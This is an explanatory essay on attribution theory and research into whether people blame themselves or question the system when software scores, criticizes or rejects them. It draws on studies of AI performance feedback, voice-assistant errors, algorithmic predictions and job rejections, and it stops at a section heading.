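# How machine scoring affects whether people blame themselves or question the system

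## Blame, causes and objections: the concepts needed

A machine score is any rating, grade, ranking or decision about a person that software produces, whether the software is a fixed formula or a language model. Someone who receives a low score can conclude "I did badly" or "the score is wrong". Psychologists call such a conclusion an attribution, and they have studied attributions since the 1950s. A person who accepts the blame for a bad score has little reason to ask anyone to check it. An overseer is a person whose job is to check an AI system's output and correct or report its errors. Overseers face a similar choice when their own judgment differs from the system's output, because they have to decide which is mistaken.

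Suppose two workers in the same call centre, Marta and Sam, both get 2 out of 5 for the quarter. Marta's manager rated her after listening to a handful of her calls, while software rated Sam using recordings of all of his. Marta can wonder whether her manager dislikes her or happened to pick a bad week. Sam would find it odd to think a program dislikes him, but he can suspect that it got words wrong because of his accent, or that it counts things that have little to do with good service. Either can also suppose that they are not much good at the job. The explanation each settles on will affect how they feel, what they expect from the next quarter and whether they complain.

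### Where a cause lies

An internal attribution explains an outcome by something about oneself, such as ability or effort, while an external attribution explains it by something outside oneself, such as the evaluator, the task or luck. The psychologist Fritz Heider made this distinction in 1958, when he wrote that people take the result of an action to depend on "factors within the person and factors within the environment". Weiner (1985) quotes this remark in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* and builds on it with a fuller account of how causes differ.

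Weiner's earlier scheme, from 1971, classified causes along two dimensions, locus (whether a cause lies inside or outside the person) and stability (whether it lasts). Each of the four combinations had a standard example: ability (internal and stable), effort (internal and unstable), task difficulty (external and stable) and luck (external and unstable). By 1985 Weiner thought these examples were badly chosen. Ability may change because people can learn. People also treat effort as a trait when they call someone lazy or industrious, and some think of luck as a property of the person. He kept the two dimensions and had by then added a third, controllability (whether someone could have willed the cause to be otherwise). Tiredness and slack effort are both internal and temporary, but the person can control only the effort. Most studies that applied statistical methods to ordinary people's judgments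 about causes found the same three dimensions.

Controllability raises the further question of who has the control. Weiner (2018) gives the case of a student who blames a poor grade on an unfair teacher: the student could not have changed the cause, but the teacher could. Applied to the call centre, the three dimensions sort the possible explanations like this:

| What the worker thinks caused the rating | Locus | Stability | Who could have changed it |
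|---|---|---|---|
| No aptitude for the job | internal | stable | nobody |
| Too little preparation this quarter | internal | unstable | the worker |
| A manager's lasting grudge | external | stable | the manager |
| Software that mishears the worker's accent | external | stable | the employer or the software's maker |
| A run of unusually angry callers | external | unstable | nobody |

Locus affects pride and self-esteem, stability affects expectations, and controllability affects anger and blame. People expect an outcome to recur when they think its cause will last, so an external attribution is not always a comfort. If Sam decides that the software will never understand his accent, he may think no worse of himself but still expect another 2 out of 5 next quarter.

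According to Weiner's review, people look for causes mainly when an outcome is bad and unexpected. A worker who expected a low score may therefore never ask where it came from.

### Blaming what one did and blaming who one is

People blame themselves when they see the cause of a bad outcome in themselves (an internal attribution) and also feel at fault. A short man who fails to make a basketball team may see his height as the cause, but he isn't blaming himself if he doesn't feel that he did anything wrong. In 1979 the psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman proposed a distinction between behavioural self-blame, which concerns something a person did ("I prepared badly"), and characterological self-blame, which concerns the kind of person they are ("I am no good"). She expected the behavioural form to be fairly healthy, because people can change what they do, and the characterological form to leave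 them helpless.

The evidence only partly supports this. In *Self-Blame Attributions in Women With Newly Diagnosed Breast Cancer*, Glinder and Compas (1999) followed 76 patients from diagnosis and asked them to rate, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely), how much they blamed themselves "for the kinds of things you did" and "for the kind of person you are". Behavioural self-blame was associated with more anxiety and depression at the time, which would not be expected if it were a healthy response. Characterological self-blame predicted more distress later, up to a year after diagnosis, even after the researchers controlled for the women's initial distress.

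Illness differs greatly from a performance rating, and most of these women blamed themselves little or not at all, so the study is more useful here for what it shows about measurement. Answers to the two questions were correlated (0.34 at diagnosis, 0.62 at three months and 0.52 at six months), so a researcher who asks only one will partly measure what the other measures. Glinder and Compas also criticize earlier studies for asking about responsibility or causes and reporting the answers as blame. Both problems affect research on machine scores, where one experimenter may ask "was it your ability?" and another "was it your fault?".

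Blaming one's behaviour can also turn into blaming one's character. The sociologist Ofer Sharone interviewed white-collar job seekers in the United States and Israel, and MIT News' *When the job search becomes a blame game* quotes one of the Americans, a former venture capitalist named Nancy. Repeated rejection without reasons moved her from feeling "there was something wrong with how I interviewed" to feeling there was "something wrong with me".

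### The self-serving bias

Most laboratory research would predict a different reaction from Nancy's. The self-serving bias is the tendency to credit oneself for success and to blame outside causes for failure. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, give the example of workers who attribute a promotion to hard work and skill but blame an unfair boss when they are denied one.

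The bias is large. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled the research on it in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, and Coalson, in an honors thesis, gives their result as an average effect of d = 0.96 across 266 studies. That means people's explanations of good and bad events differed by nearly one standard deviation in the flattering direction. Many of those studies used imagined events. The effect is smaller but still substantial for real sporting results. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases*, which covers 69 studies of athletes, puts it at 0.62 for personal success and failure, with some sign that unflattering results went unpublished.

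People show the bias even when nobody asks them about causes. Korn, Rosenblau and colleagues (2016), in *Performance Feedback Processing Is Positively Biased As Predicted by Attribution Theory*, had 25 participants watch 96 short videos of actors expressing emotions and rate how credible each performance was. The participants then took a test on naming the emotions and rated the actors again. They tended to lower an actor's rating after hearing that their answer was wrong and raise it after hearing that it was right. The correctness of the answers alone, without feedback, could not explain the pattern. The sample is small, but the behaviour resembles Sam's if he reads his rating and decides that the software is no good.

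It is less clear why people do this. Shepperd and colleagues think that wounded pride and ordinary reasoning both contribute. People usually expect to do well because they believe in their own ability, so when they fail, they look for other causes before they doubt it. If this is right, the bias should shrink among people who expect to fail, and it does, sometimes even reversing. It is also weaker in people with low self-esteem and in East Asian samples. In a 1976 experiment covered in their review, participants made more self-serving attributions when the experimenter described the test as well validated than when the experimenter described it as new and unproven, probably because a bad result on a good test is more threatening. This suggests that we shouldn't assume a respected test makes people blame themselves.

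Outside the laboratory, the bias can disappear. In Fortune's *It's not just the economy* (2014), Sharone draws on more than 170 interviews and reports that many unemployed Americans had come to feel "flawed", while Israelis who had been out of work just as long blamed a flawed system. The Americans blamed outsourcing or the economy for the loss of their old jobs, and blamed themselves only when they failed to find new ones. Sharone attributes the national difference to hiring practices. American employers hire on personal chemistry, whereas Israeli firms more often screen applicants with tests, which the applicants can resent as unfair. The interviews cannot rule out other differences between the two countries as the cause, but they suggest that how an evaluator judges people affects whether they blame themselves or the system.

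The self-serving bias is the baseline for machine scores. Even if it made no difference whether a manager or a program did the rating, we would expect most people to find fault with a poor rating. Evidence that machines make people blame themselves therefore has to show a departure from this tendency. If the claim is instead that machines are easy to dismiss, the evidence has to show that people dismiss them more than they already dismiss human judges.

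### How an explanation changes a belief

Attributions matter more if they affect what people believe about themselves than if they are only things people say afterwards. Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, measured how attributions affect people's views of their own ability. They analysed data from 64 students at a German university, who estimated things like the height of houses and the weight of animals. The students said how well they expected to do before each estimate, and afterwards saw a percentile that supposedly compared them with 350 earlier participants. The researchers had planned this feedback in advance so that it was mostly above expectations for some kinds of question and mostly below for others.

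For half of the question types, the students also learned that the computer might tamper with the feedback. The researchers' paper, *When success doesn't stick*, describes the icons that marked these trials: an angel robot that could improve a result and a devil robot that could worsen it. After each such trial, the students judged whether the feedback was genuine or manipulated, in effect choosing between an internal and an external attribution.

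Mayer and colleagues then fitted several mathematical models to the students' changing expectations. The one that did best has this core:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (feedback − old expectation) × (1 − s)

The difference in the first bracket is the surprise. The learning rate α is the share of the surprise that a person incorporates, and it differs for bad and good surprises. The discount s applies only when the person thinks the computer manipulated the feedback; otherwise the last bracket drops out. The full equation also includes the factor (1 − w·ND), which reduces the influence of feedback near the ends of the percentile scale. The example below omits this factor because it would shrink both results in the same proportion.

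Suppose a person expects to score 60 and scores 40, a surprise of −20. The median learning rate for bad surprises was 0.24, so a person who accepts the feedback as genuine lowers the expectation by 0.24 × 20 = 4.8, to 55.2. The average discount for blaming the computer was 0.51, so a person who does that lowers it by 4.8 × 0.49, or about 2.4, to about 57.6. The external explanation roughly halves the drop but does not prevent it. If the same score of 40 came five times in a row, the model would lower the first person's expectation to about 45 and the second's to about 51, even if the second person blamed the computer every time.

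These data showed two opposing biases. The students attributed worse-than-expected feedback to manipulation more often than better-than-expected feedback, which is the self-serving bias again, and this tendency was stronger in students with higher self-esteem. But they also learned faster from bad surprises than from good ones, and the median learning rate for good surprises was only 0.11. So people may be quick to explain away a bad score and still be affected by it more than by a good one.

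The raw ratings broadly agree with the figure of one half. Mostly bad feedback lowered expectations by 0.47 points per trial when tampering was impossible and by 0.23 when it was possible, although in the second case expectations also drifted down under mostly good feedback. But the figure comes from a model that the researchers had not preregistered, and they dropped the preregistered one when this one fitted better. The students also decided for themselves which feedback to call manipulated, so some may have doubted the results they were already inclined to ignore. Finally, the experimenters had given the students an external explanation in advance, the devil robot, whereas Sam would have to think of the software's faults unprompted.

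### From a low score to an objection

Contesting a score means any act that asks for it to be checked or changed: a query, a complaint, an appeal or a lawsuit. Legal scholars have long asked why so few people who suffer harm take any of these steps. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, split the process into naming (seeing that one has suffered an injury), blaming (holding somebody else at fault) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). They argue that most cases drop out long before any court or office hears of them. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once they stopped taking this for granted. They also expect people who blame themselves to be less likely to see that they have been injured and,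 if they do see it, less likely to speak up.

For scores, the process has four steps: a person receives a score, attributes it to a cause, judges whether it is fair and decides whether to contest it. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others do not.

The chain may never start, because the person does not see the score or does not realise that it is low. It may also stop at attribution, if the person takes the blame. Judging whether the result is fair is a separate step, although it is easy to confuse with attribution. *Social Psychology and the Emergence of Disputes* (Coates and Penrod, 1980) describes a woman who loses a promotion to a man. She may be upset, but she is likely to accept the result as fair if she thinks he is better qualified. Marta, likewise, could blame her rating on a run of angry callers and not feel wronged, provided that everyone else had the same callers.

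A person who feels wronged may do nothing, or may complain only to friends and not to anyone who could change the result. Coates and Penrod add that people mostly act when they believe they can influence what happens. For problems that people want stopped, they predict that action is most likely when the cause seems neither fleeting nor permanent. If Sam thinks the software had a passing glitch, he will wait for it to pass. If he thinks nothing will ever fix it, he will put up with it or leave. He is most likely to complain if he thinks the fault will persist until somebody corrects it. This prediction comes from theory, and Coates and Penrod called their essay exploratory, but it explains how two people who both blame the machine could behave quite differently.

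Later links can also influence earlier ones. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2003), in *High Procedural Fairness Heightens the Effect of Outcome Favorability on Self-Evaluations*, found that people use the fairness of a procedure as evidence about themselves. A bad result is harder to explain away when the process was careful, so fair treatment can increase self-blame. In the three studies of *Procedural fairness, outcome favorability, and judgments of an authority*, employees held an authority more responsible for bad outcomes when its procedures were less fair. An employer who makes scoring look more rigorous may therefore get fewer complaints, even if the scores are no more accurate.

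There are three competing views of how machine scoring affects this chain. The first is that machine scores lead people to blame themselves, because they believe software has no feelings, motives or favourites (perceived objectivity) and so cannot blame a low score on a biased judge. The second is that people dismiss machine scores more easily than human judgments, because they doubt that a program can understand what they did. The third is that institutions matter more than psychology, because who objects depends on who learns of the score, who gets reasons for it and who has an appeal route they can afford to use.

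## The case that machine scores make people blame themselves

People can blame a bad rating on the bias of the person who gave it. An employee who gets a harsh review may suspect that her manager dislikes her or is protecting a favourite, in which case the review is weak evidence about her work. The argument is that someone who gets the same review from a program has nobody to suspect, so she is more likely to conclude that she did badly.

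Wang, Long and colleagues (2025) develop and test this argument in *A comparative study on human or AI delivering negative performance feedback*. They draw on research showing that employees tend to blame outside causes when they think a manager criticizes them out of malice, and to look for causes in themselves when they think the manager wants to help them improve. Since an AI works from data and seems to have few intentions of its own, they expect people to see less malice in its criticism and to attribute more of it to their own shortcomings.

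Wang and colleagues regard this as a benefit. Criticism from managers often leaves employees anxious or embarrassed, and it can sour the relationship. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 Gallup survey in which only about 10% of employees who felt disappointed or frustrated after such criticism went on to put in effort or improve. If employees are less defensive towards software, they may be more likely to act on its feedback.

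The argument has a gap, because people who lose one excuse may find another. Sam, for example, could decide that the call-centre software misheard his accent. The argument works only if people cannot easily replace suspicion of the rater with another excuse.

The claim about motives has better evidence. *Research on performance incentive mechanisms of negative feedback under human-AI Interaction* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared employees' reactions to criticism from an AI and from human leaders. Employees were less inclined to think the AI's criticism was meant to hurt them and more inclined to think it was meant to improve their performance, and they performed better as a result. The AI's advantage was larger over authoritarian leaders and smaller over benevolent ones. We would expect this if people dismiss criticism when they suspect the critic's motives, because a kind manager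 gives them less to suspect. But these employees seem to have credited the AI with a good motive rather than none, so they may have taken its criticism to heart because it looked helpful, not because they had nobody to blame.

### Bad news from an AI

Wang and colleagues ran four experiments with 598 people in total. In the first, 128 people imagined that they sold products by phone in a call centre, where a quality department analysed their recorded calls. They read that their performance was below the department's average and among its lowest. Half got this message from an AI system and half from a trained sales manager. On a scale from 1 to 7, the AI group rated their desire to improve at 5.49 on average, and the manager group rated theirs at 4.94.

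In the other three experiments, employees from various industries did either subjective tasks, such as settling a conflict between colleagues, or objective ones, such as forecasting a product's sales. They then learned that they had done worse than about 80% of the other participants. The feedback appeared on screen after two minutes in Experiment 2 and arrived by email after about 20 minutes in Experiment 3.

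In each of the first three experiments, everyone got the same false feedback, whatever they had written. For Experiment 4, the researchers trained assistants to score people's actual answers and comment on them in a live chat, posing as either a human assessor or an AI. But everyone still got the same total of 61.95 out of 100 and the same low rank.

The table gives the average motivation to improve in the three experiments that varied the task.

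| Experiment | Task | Criticism from an AI | Criticism from a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (160 people) | objective | 5.71 | 4.60 | +1.11 |
| 2 | subjective | 5.63 | 6.13 | −0.50 |
| 3 (150 people) | objective | 5.60 | 4.35 | +1.25 |
| 3 | subjective | 4.57 | 4.92 | −0.35 |
| 4 (160 people) | objective | 6.19 | 5.09 | +1.10 |
| 4 | subjective | 5.95 | 6.43 | −0.48 |

Across both kinds of task combined, the AI's criticism motivated people more than the human manager's in every experiment. These overall differences are modest, and their p-values (0.019 to 0.048) are fairly close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. There is much stronger evidence that the difference between the AI and the human depends on the kind of task (p < 0.001 in each experiment), although the human's advantage on subjective tasks in Experiment 3 could be chance (p = 0.085). The AI's overall advantage also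 depends on the design, because about half the participants had each kind of task, so a large gain on objective tasks outweighed a smaller loss on subjective ones. In a workplace where most tasks are subjective, these results would favour the human manager.

### What people said about the cause

Experiments 3 and 4 also measured attributions, using six questions answered from 1 to 7. Three were about internal causes, such as the person's own effort, and three were about external causes, such as circumstances like hard questions.

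Wang and colleagues used these answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through something in between. The calculation multiplies two quantities:

indirect effect = (rise in internal attribution when the critic is an AI) × (rise in motivation per point of internal attribution)

The result was 0.17 in both experiments, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.015 to 0.350 and 0.017 to 0.359. Both intervals barely exclude zero. Such results are usually in points on the outcome scale. If these are, internal attribution accounts for a little under half of the overall difference in motivation in Experiment 3 (0.40 points) and a little over half in Experiment 4 (0.31 points).

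These averages again combine opposite results. People attributed criticism to themselves more when it came from the AI than when it came from the human if the task was objective, but less if it was subjective. In Experiment 4, the confidence interval for the indirect effect ran from 0.241 to 0.669 for objective tasks and from −0.373 to −0.035 for subjective ones.

Suspicion of motives cannot explain this reversal by itself, because a manager can be as spiteful about a sales forecast as about the handling of a quarrel, and nobody thinks software becomes spiteful when the task changes. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that people trust a human more to judge how they deal with others, and trust an AI more with numbers. If so, people's acceptance of criticism depends on whether they think the critic is competent to give it, as well as whether they think the critic is biased.

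The results for external attribution do not fit the argument well either. If people look inward because they have lost an excuse, they should blame outside causes less when the critic is an AI. In Experiment 3 they blamed outside causes slightly more (3.92 against 3.60), although that difference could easily be chance. Neither experiment showed an indirect effect through external attribution. (The estimate printed for Experiment 4, −0.10, lies outside its own confidence interval, −0.086 to 0.011, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.) Wang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by blaming outside causes to some extent, whoever criticizes them (the self-serving bias). This suggests that people who cannot suspect the rater find other excuses.

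A question about hard tasks does not measure suspicion of the rater, but the researchers also asked something closer, which was how fair the feedback was, including whether it was biased or neutral. Participants rated the AI as fairer, at 5.31 against 4.84 in Experiment 3 and 6.14 against 5.74 in Experiment 4, but these ratings did not account for the difference in motivation. Wang and colleagues conclude that they have ruled out fairness as a rival explanation, but the result also raises a problem for their own. If people look for causes in themselves because a machine seems unbiased, its apparent lack of bias should account for at least part of the effect. It might do so only by first raising internal attribution, but they do not report testing that sequence.

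People seem to have taken the AI's feedback more personally than the human's, even though they didn't think it was more accurate. In Experiment 3, they rated the accuracy of the AI's feedback at 3.80 and the human's at 3.78, both slightly below the middle of the scale.

### Is this self-blame?

These questions did not measure the sense of fault that self-blame requires. Wang and colleagues' example of an internal question is about effort, and someone who thinks "I should have tried harder" may feel at fault or may just plan to try harder next time. The researchers did not analyse effort and ability separately, but recommend that future studies do. If the rise in internal attribution was mostly about effort, that would explain why motivation also rose, since people have less reason to try again when they think they lack the ability.

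It is also unclear whether people's motivation or their beliefs about causes came first. Wang and colleagues describe a questionnaire in which people rated their motivation before they answered the questions about causes. Someone who has just reported a strong wish to improve may be more likely to say that effort made the difference. A mediation analysis cannot settle the order, because the answers were all collected in one sitting.

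Wang and colleagues recommend that companies use AI to deliver criticism of objective work, which makes sense if the criticism is correct. But in the first three experiments, the verdict did not depend on participants' work, so every participant who attributed it to their own effort was mistaken. Attributing criticism to one's own effort counts as a benefit for motivation, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes people will notice wrong scores.

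None of the four experiments measured whether participants wanted to question the result. In Experiment 3, the AI's email ended with a note that an AI assistant had sent it automatically and that recipients should not reply, while the human's email had no such note. The note is realistic, but it means the two groups differed in whether they could reply as well as in who had judged them.

The main result therefore covers only Chinese employees working on objective tasks, who attributed criticism more to themselves when it came from an AI. It may not hold in other situations, and an experiment on rejected applications found more self-blame after a human's decision.

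### Making sense of a random meter

Wang and colleagues' participants had no easy way to check their rank. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) used a system that appeared to rate people's moods, which people should know better than any machine does. They asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As the participants typed, a gauge on the page moved between negative and positive, and a caption described it as the output of an algorithm that assessed their writing. In fact, the gauge moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slow drift in one direction.

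Participants' median rating of the algorithm's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate. Some had tested it, including one who typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times and took this as a sign that the algorithm recognized pleasant words.

One participant blamed themselves for the mismatch, writing, "I did not give it enough to work with." Another first called the gauge somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, then decided it was rather accurate because the other two had been very positive. A third got a very negative reading and thought the text alone deserved something closer to neutral, but added that the week had been hard. Springer and colleagues interpret remarks like this as a belief that the algorithm could detect how the person really felt, beyond what they had written.

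Only the remark about not giving the gauge enough to work with comes close to self-blame. The other two people changed their view of the evidence to fit the reading. They therefore didn't recognize an error, and people who think a score is right have no reason to ask whose fault it is. Springer and colleagues attribute this reinterpretation partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports an existing belief, and partly to the page's description of the gauge as an intelligent algorithm.

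They call their study a small pilot, and four of the 12 participants were contacts of theirs whose reactions they used to improve the page. Participants had nothing at stake, and moods are vague enough that many readings can seem right. The study also didn't compare the system with a person, so participants might have believed a stranger's equally random guesses just as readily. But their deference resembles what Springer and colleagues report from an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users could correct their profiles but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with them. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am".

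### Blaming the device and feeling inadequate

When a voice assistant replies "I didn't understand what you said," the user has to decide whether they spoke badly or the device works badly, even though the reply isn't a rating. Researchers have studied this choice among people who often encounter such errors. In an earlier test, speech recognition systems from five large companies got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans.

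Wenzel and colleagues (2023) cite these figures and ran an experiment to measure how such errors affect people. They recruited 108 regular users of voice technology, half of them Black and half white, and told them they would be trying a new assistant over a video call. The researchers were actually playing scripted replies in a synthetic voice. About 36% of the replies were wrong for half the participants, and about 7% for the others. The researchers had chosen the errors in advance, so nobody's speech could have caused them.

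Black participants who got many errors were more self-conscious and in a less positive mood than those who got few, and they had lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their group. The number of errors made little difference to white participants on most measures, though their individual self-esteem did fall, by less than that of Black participants. Wenzel and colleagues attribute the difference to Black Americans' experiences with other people, who often misunderstand them or ask them to repeat themselves, and to stereotypes about how they speak. An error that a white user dismisses can remind a Black user of these experiences.

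Black participants also rated the assistant lower when it made many errors (4.46 on average) than when it made few (5.30). White participants' ratings did not differ significantly (5.06 with many errors and 4.77 with few). The group whose self-esteem suffered most therefore also thought less of the technology when it made more errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people blame either themselves or the machine.

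However, the experiment did not show that anyone blamed themselves. Wenzel and colleagues describe the reactions as internalizing, but they measured feelings and self-esteem, not what people thought caused the errors. A person may be certain that a device is at fault and still feel embarrassed when it fails in front of a researcher.

*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) is a diary study of 30 African American users, most of whom blamed the technology for errors. Nine said that its makers had not designed it for accents or slang, and six said that it did not understand them or their way of speaking. Only five (17%) attributed the errors to how they had spoken, for instance too fast. This low number is more striking because the researchers had selected people who believed that errors happened because of the way they speak. It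 also shows that this belief is ambiguous, since people can attribute errors to the way they speak and still think the device should be able to handle it.

Even so, 28 of the 30 said they changed how they spoke so that the technology would understand them. People who blame the machine may still fix the problem themselves, because they want to send the message or set the timer.

The newest evidence comes from *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026), which surveyed and interviewed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. Just over half (53.5%) reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion as a problem with voice technology, and 27.4% reported feeling self-conscious about their speech. Some interviewees expressed both reactions at once. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said the technology was not made for them, yet described always wondering "what am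 I doing wrong" when it failed, and added that "it's really not your fault". A participant in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language".

Liang and Wassink say that many participants took the failures as personal inadequacy, but they do not count how many, and they did not recruit a random sample, so their study is better evidence that the combination exists than of how common it is. They also mention a possible reason, from research on women of colour at work. These women tend to feel shame and blame themselves when colleagues overlook them, which is ambiguous, but tend to get angry when colleagues confuse them with someone else, which is harder to excuse. A machine's errors are often ambiguous too, since users rarely learn why it failed. Another Tucson participant noticed that most people had no trouble with the device and asked, "why am I the only one struggling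 with this".

These studies suggest that blaming oneself more does not necessarily mean blaming outside causes less. Wang and colleagues' participants likewise blamed themselves more for an AI's verdict on an objective task without clearly blaming outside causes less. If both reactions can rise together, someone who distrusts a system may still blame themselves. The speech studies offer little evidence on whether machines are worse than people in this respect, because none compared a device that misunderstands with a person who does.

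### Scores that come true without self-blame

A machine score can also change what people do afterwards. An experiment in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) gives a reason to be careful about inferring that workers who start to perform badly after a low score have accepted it.

The 566 participants played a game about trust. An investor has 10 units of money and either keeps them or gives them all to a borrower. If the investor gives them away, the borrower receives 30 units and may return any amount, including nothing. All the participants were borrowers. In the main version, they learned that a machine-learning model had used their questionnaire answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, and that the investor had seen the prediction.

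Borrowers returned 12.15 units on average without a prediction, 13.45 with a favourable one and 9.13 with an unfavourable one. The predictions thus moved borrowers towards the predicted behaviour, mainly when the predictions were wrong. Bauer and Gill used a separate question to identify people who generally return favours. When the model wrongly predicted that these people would be selfish, they returned 9.49 units instead of 13.73. When it wrongly predicted that less generous people would be generous, they returned 12.46 instead of 9.41. Correct predictions made no significant difference.

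Bauer and Gill attribute the effect of the predictions on repayments to borrowers' beliefs about how much the investor expected back, not to self-blame. When asked, borrowers thought that the investor expected 12.56 units without a prediction. With an unfavourable prediction, they thought 9.14 if the investor had not seen it, and only 5.79 if the investor had seen it and invested anyway. Once Bauer and Gill took these beliefs into account, the effect almost disappeared.

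They suggest two reasons for the shift. One is anchoring, in which people's judgment moves towards a number or suggestion they have seen. The other is what economists call moral wiggle room, an ambiguity that lets people act selfishly without feeling guilty. A borrower can reason that an investor who ignored a warning cannot have expected much back. The borrower then keeps more of the money without feeling guilty, which is close to the opposite of self-blame.

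The design makes it still less likely that borrowers had changed their view of themselves, because they decided how much to return under each possible prediction about their character before they learned which one applied to them.

Bauer and Gill also ran versions in which human experts made the prediction. When the investor had overruled an unfavourable prediction, it came true only if an algorithm had made it. They think this is because borrowers had different ideas about why an investor would overrule an algorithm and why one would overrule an expert. This is a difference between machine and human scores, but it concerns what people believe about a third person who uses the score.

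A worker who eases off after a wrong low score, because the employer seems to expect little, will soon have a record that matches it. An appeal then becomes harder to win, even if the worker never believed the score. For someone who wants to challenge a score, the reason for the drop in performance may therefore matter less than the drop itself. But researchers cannot tell from such a record whether the worker felt at fault. To find out, they have to ask people about causes, with separate questions about ability, effort, the task and the rater, and compare the answers people give after a machine's verdict with those they give after the same verdict from a person. Wang and colleagues come closest to doing this, but they did not ask people directly whether they suspected the rater's motives.

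## The case that machine scores are easier to dismiss

Wang and colleagues expect people to take criticism from software more personally because software has no motives to suspect. The opposing argument is that software has no feelings about the people it rates because it doesn't know them. It has only processed some recordings or an application form, so people may think its verdict has little to do with them.

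Marta's manager, for instance, sees her at work every day. When the manager gives her 2 out of 5, Marta learns that someone she knows thinks poorly of her. Sam got the same rating from software, which has no opinion of him and no record of him helping a new colleague. He can tell himself that the number describes only his recordings.

This argument claims that people treat a machine's score as weaker evidence about their ability, and that the score hurts less because nobody has come to think less of them. The second claim could be true without the first, since someone could feel no shame about a machine's score and still believe it.

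### Rejected by a person or by an algorithm

The most direct evidence comes from job applications. *Why Always Me?* (Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier, 2025) compared reactions to online rejections by a human and by an algorithm. According to Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026), applicants rejected by a human reported more rumination, or brooding over the rejection (d = 0.51, p = 0.004), and more self-blame (d = 0.46, p = 0.009). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average applicant rejected by a human blamed themselves more than about 68% of those rejected by an algorithm did.

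The applicants also more often attributed an algorithm's rejection to an impersonal mismatch, such as being better suited to a different task. When a human rejected them, they often thought they had sent a weak application or were worse than the other candidates.

Immediate emotions did not differ significantly between the groups, and Arlinghaus and colleagues conclude that a human's rejection may do more harm later even though it feels no worse at the time. That contrast is less secure than it looks. Negative emotions were also somewhat stronger after a human's rejection (d = 0.33, p = 0.070), and the study was probably too small to tell this difference from zero. For two groups of equal size, the test statistic t depends on the effect size d and the total number of people N:

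t ≈ d × √N / 2

The p-value for rumination corresponds to a t of about 2.9, which implies a sample of about 130 people (N ≈ (2 × 2.9 / 0.51)²). With a sample that size, each effect size has a margin of error of about ±0.34. The true difference in negative emotions could therefore be between about zero and 0.67, a range that includes the estimate for self-blame. A human's rejection may well feel worse from the start.

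The statistical evidence is stronger for rumination and self-blame. The researchers compared the groups on five measures, and both p-values are below 0.01, the threshold under a strict correction for five comparisons.

These findings point the opposite way from Wang and colleagues' results on objective tasks, but the situations differ. An employer chooses among applicants for a particular job, so a rejected applicant can suppose that another job would have suited them better. That is harder to suppose for someone who has just finished a task and been told they did worse than 80% of other people.

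### Taking credit and placing blame

If people think a machine's judgment is weak evidence about them, they should discount its praise as well as its criticism. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies that tested both. Participants applied for loans, memberships and other things, and learned that either an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected them. They then said what they thought of the company.

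Participants thought better of a company when an employee accepted them than when an algorithm did, but who made the decision mattered less when they were rejected. Managers had predicted otherwise. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*, Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, says that companies often hesitate to use algorithms because they worry about how customers will take bad news.

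Yalcin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people explain acceptances and rejections. People want to take credit for an acceptance, and a human decision makes this easier. An applicant can think that the employee noticed something special about them, whereas an algorithm "would reduce you to a number just like everyone else", as Gizem Yalcin puts it in an article from Rotterdam School of Management (2022). After a rejection, people want to protect their self-esteem, so they look for somebody or something else to blame. They find this about equally easy whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, though Puntoni says they do it in different ways.

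On this account, people should react to a rejection in much the same way whether it comes from a machine or a human. The self-serving bias already leads them to discount a human's rejection, so the added excuse that an algorithm doesn't know them should change little. People have no reason to look for excuses after an acceptance, so their sense that the algorithm doesn't know them can affect how they react.

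Puntoni finds this slightly ironic because people expect algorithms to be more objective than humans. An algorithm's approval should therefore be better evidence that they deserved it, but they don't seem to reason this way. This supports the claim that people see a machine's judgment as less informative about them, at least when it is favourable. It is also some evidence against the view that people take machine scores more personally because they see them as objective.

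This seems to conflict with the finding that applicants blamed themselves less after an algorithm rejected them, but the two projects may have measured different things. A person can think equally badly of two companies and still blame themselves more for one rejection than for the other. People who find it easy to blame the decision-maker can also blame themselves, as some users of speech recognition did. However, Yalcin and colleagues studied people in the role of customers, and someone turned down by a country club may have less at stake than someone who needs a job.

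In the country club study, all participants were accepted, and they felt better about the club when a person called Sam had reviewed their application than when a plain algorithm had. An algorithm with a human name and a cartoon face did about as well as the real person. Telling participants that an employee monitored the algorithm's decisions did not have the same benefit. This fits the idea that people want to feel somebody has considered them, which an employee who only monitors the algorithm has not done.

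In another of the studies, customers assumed that a human had made a decision when the company did not say who had made it. This limits where the argument applies, because people who don't know that software scored them can't dismiss the score on the ground that software has no personal knowledge of them.

### Less shame, but also less confidence

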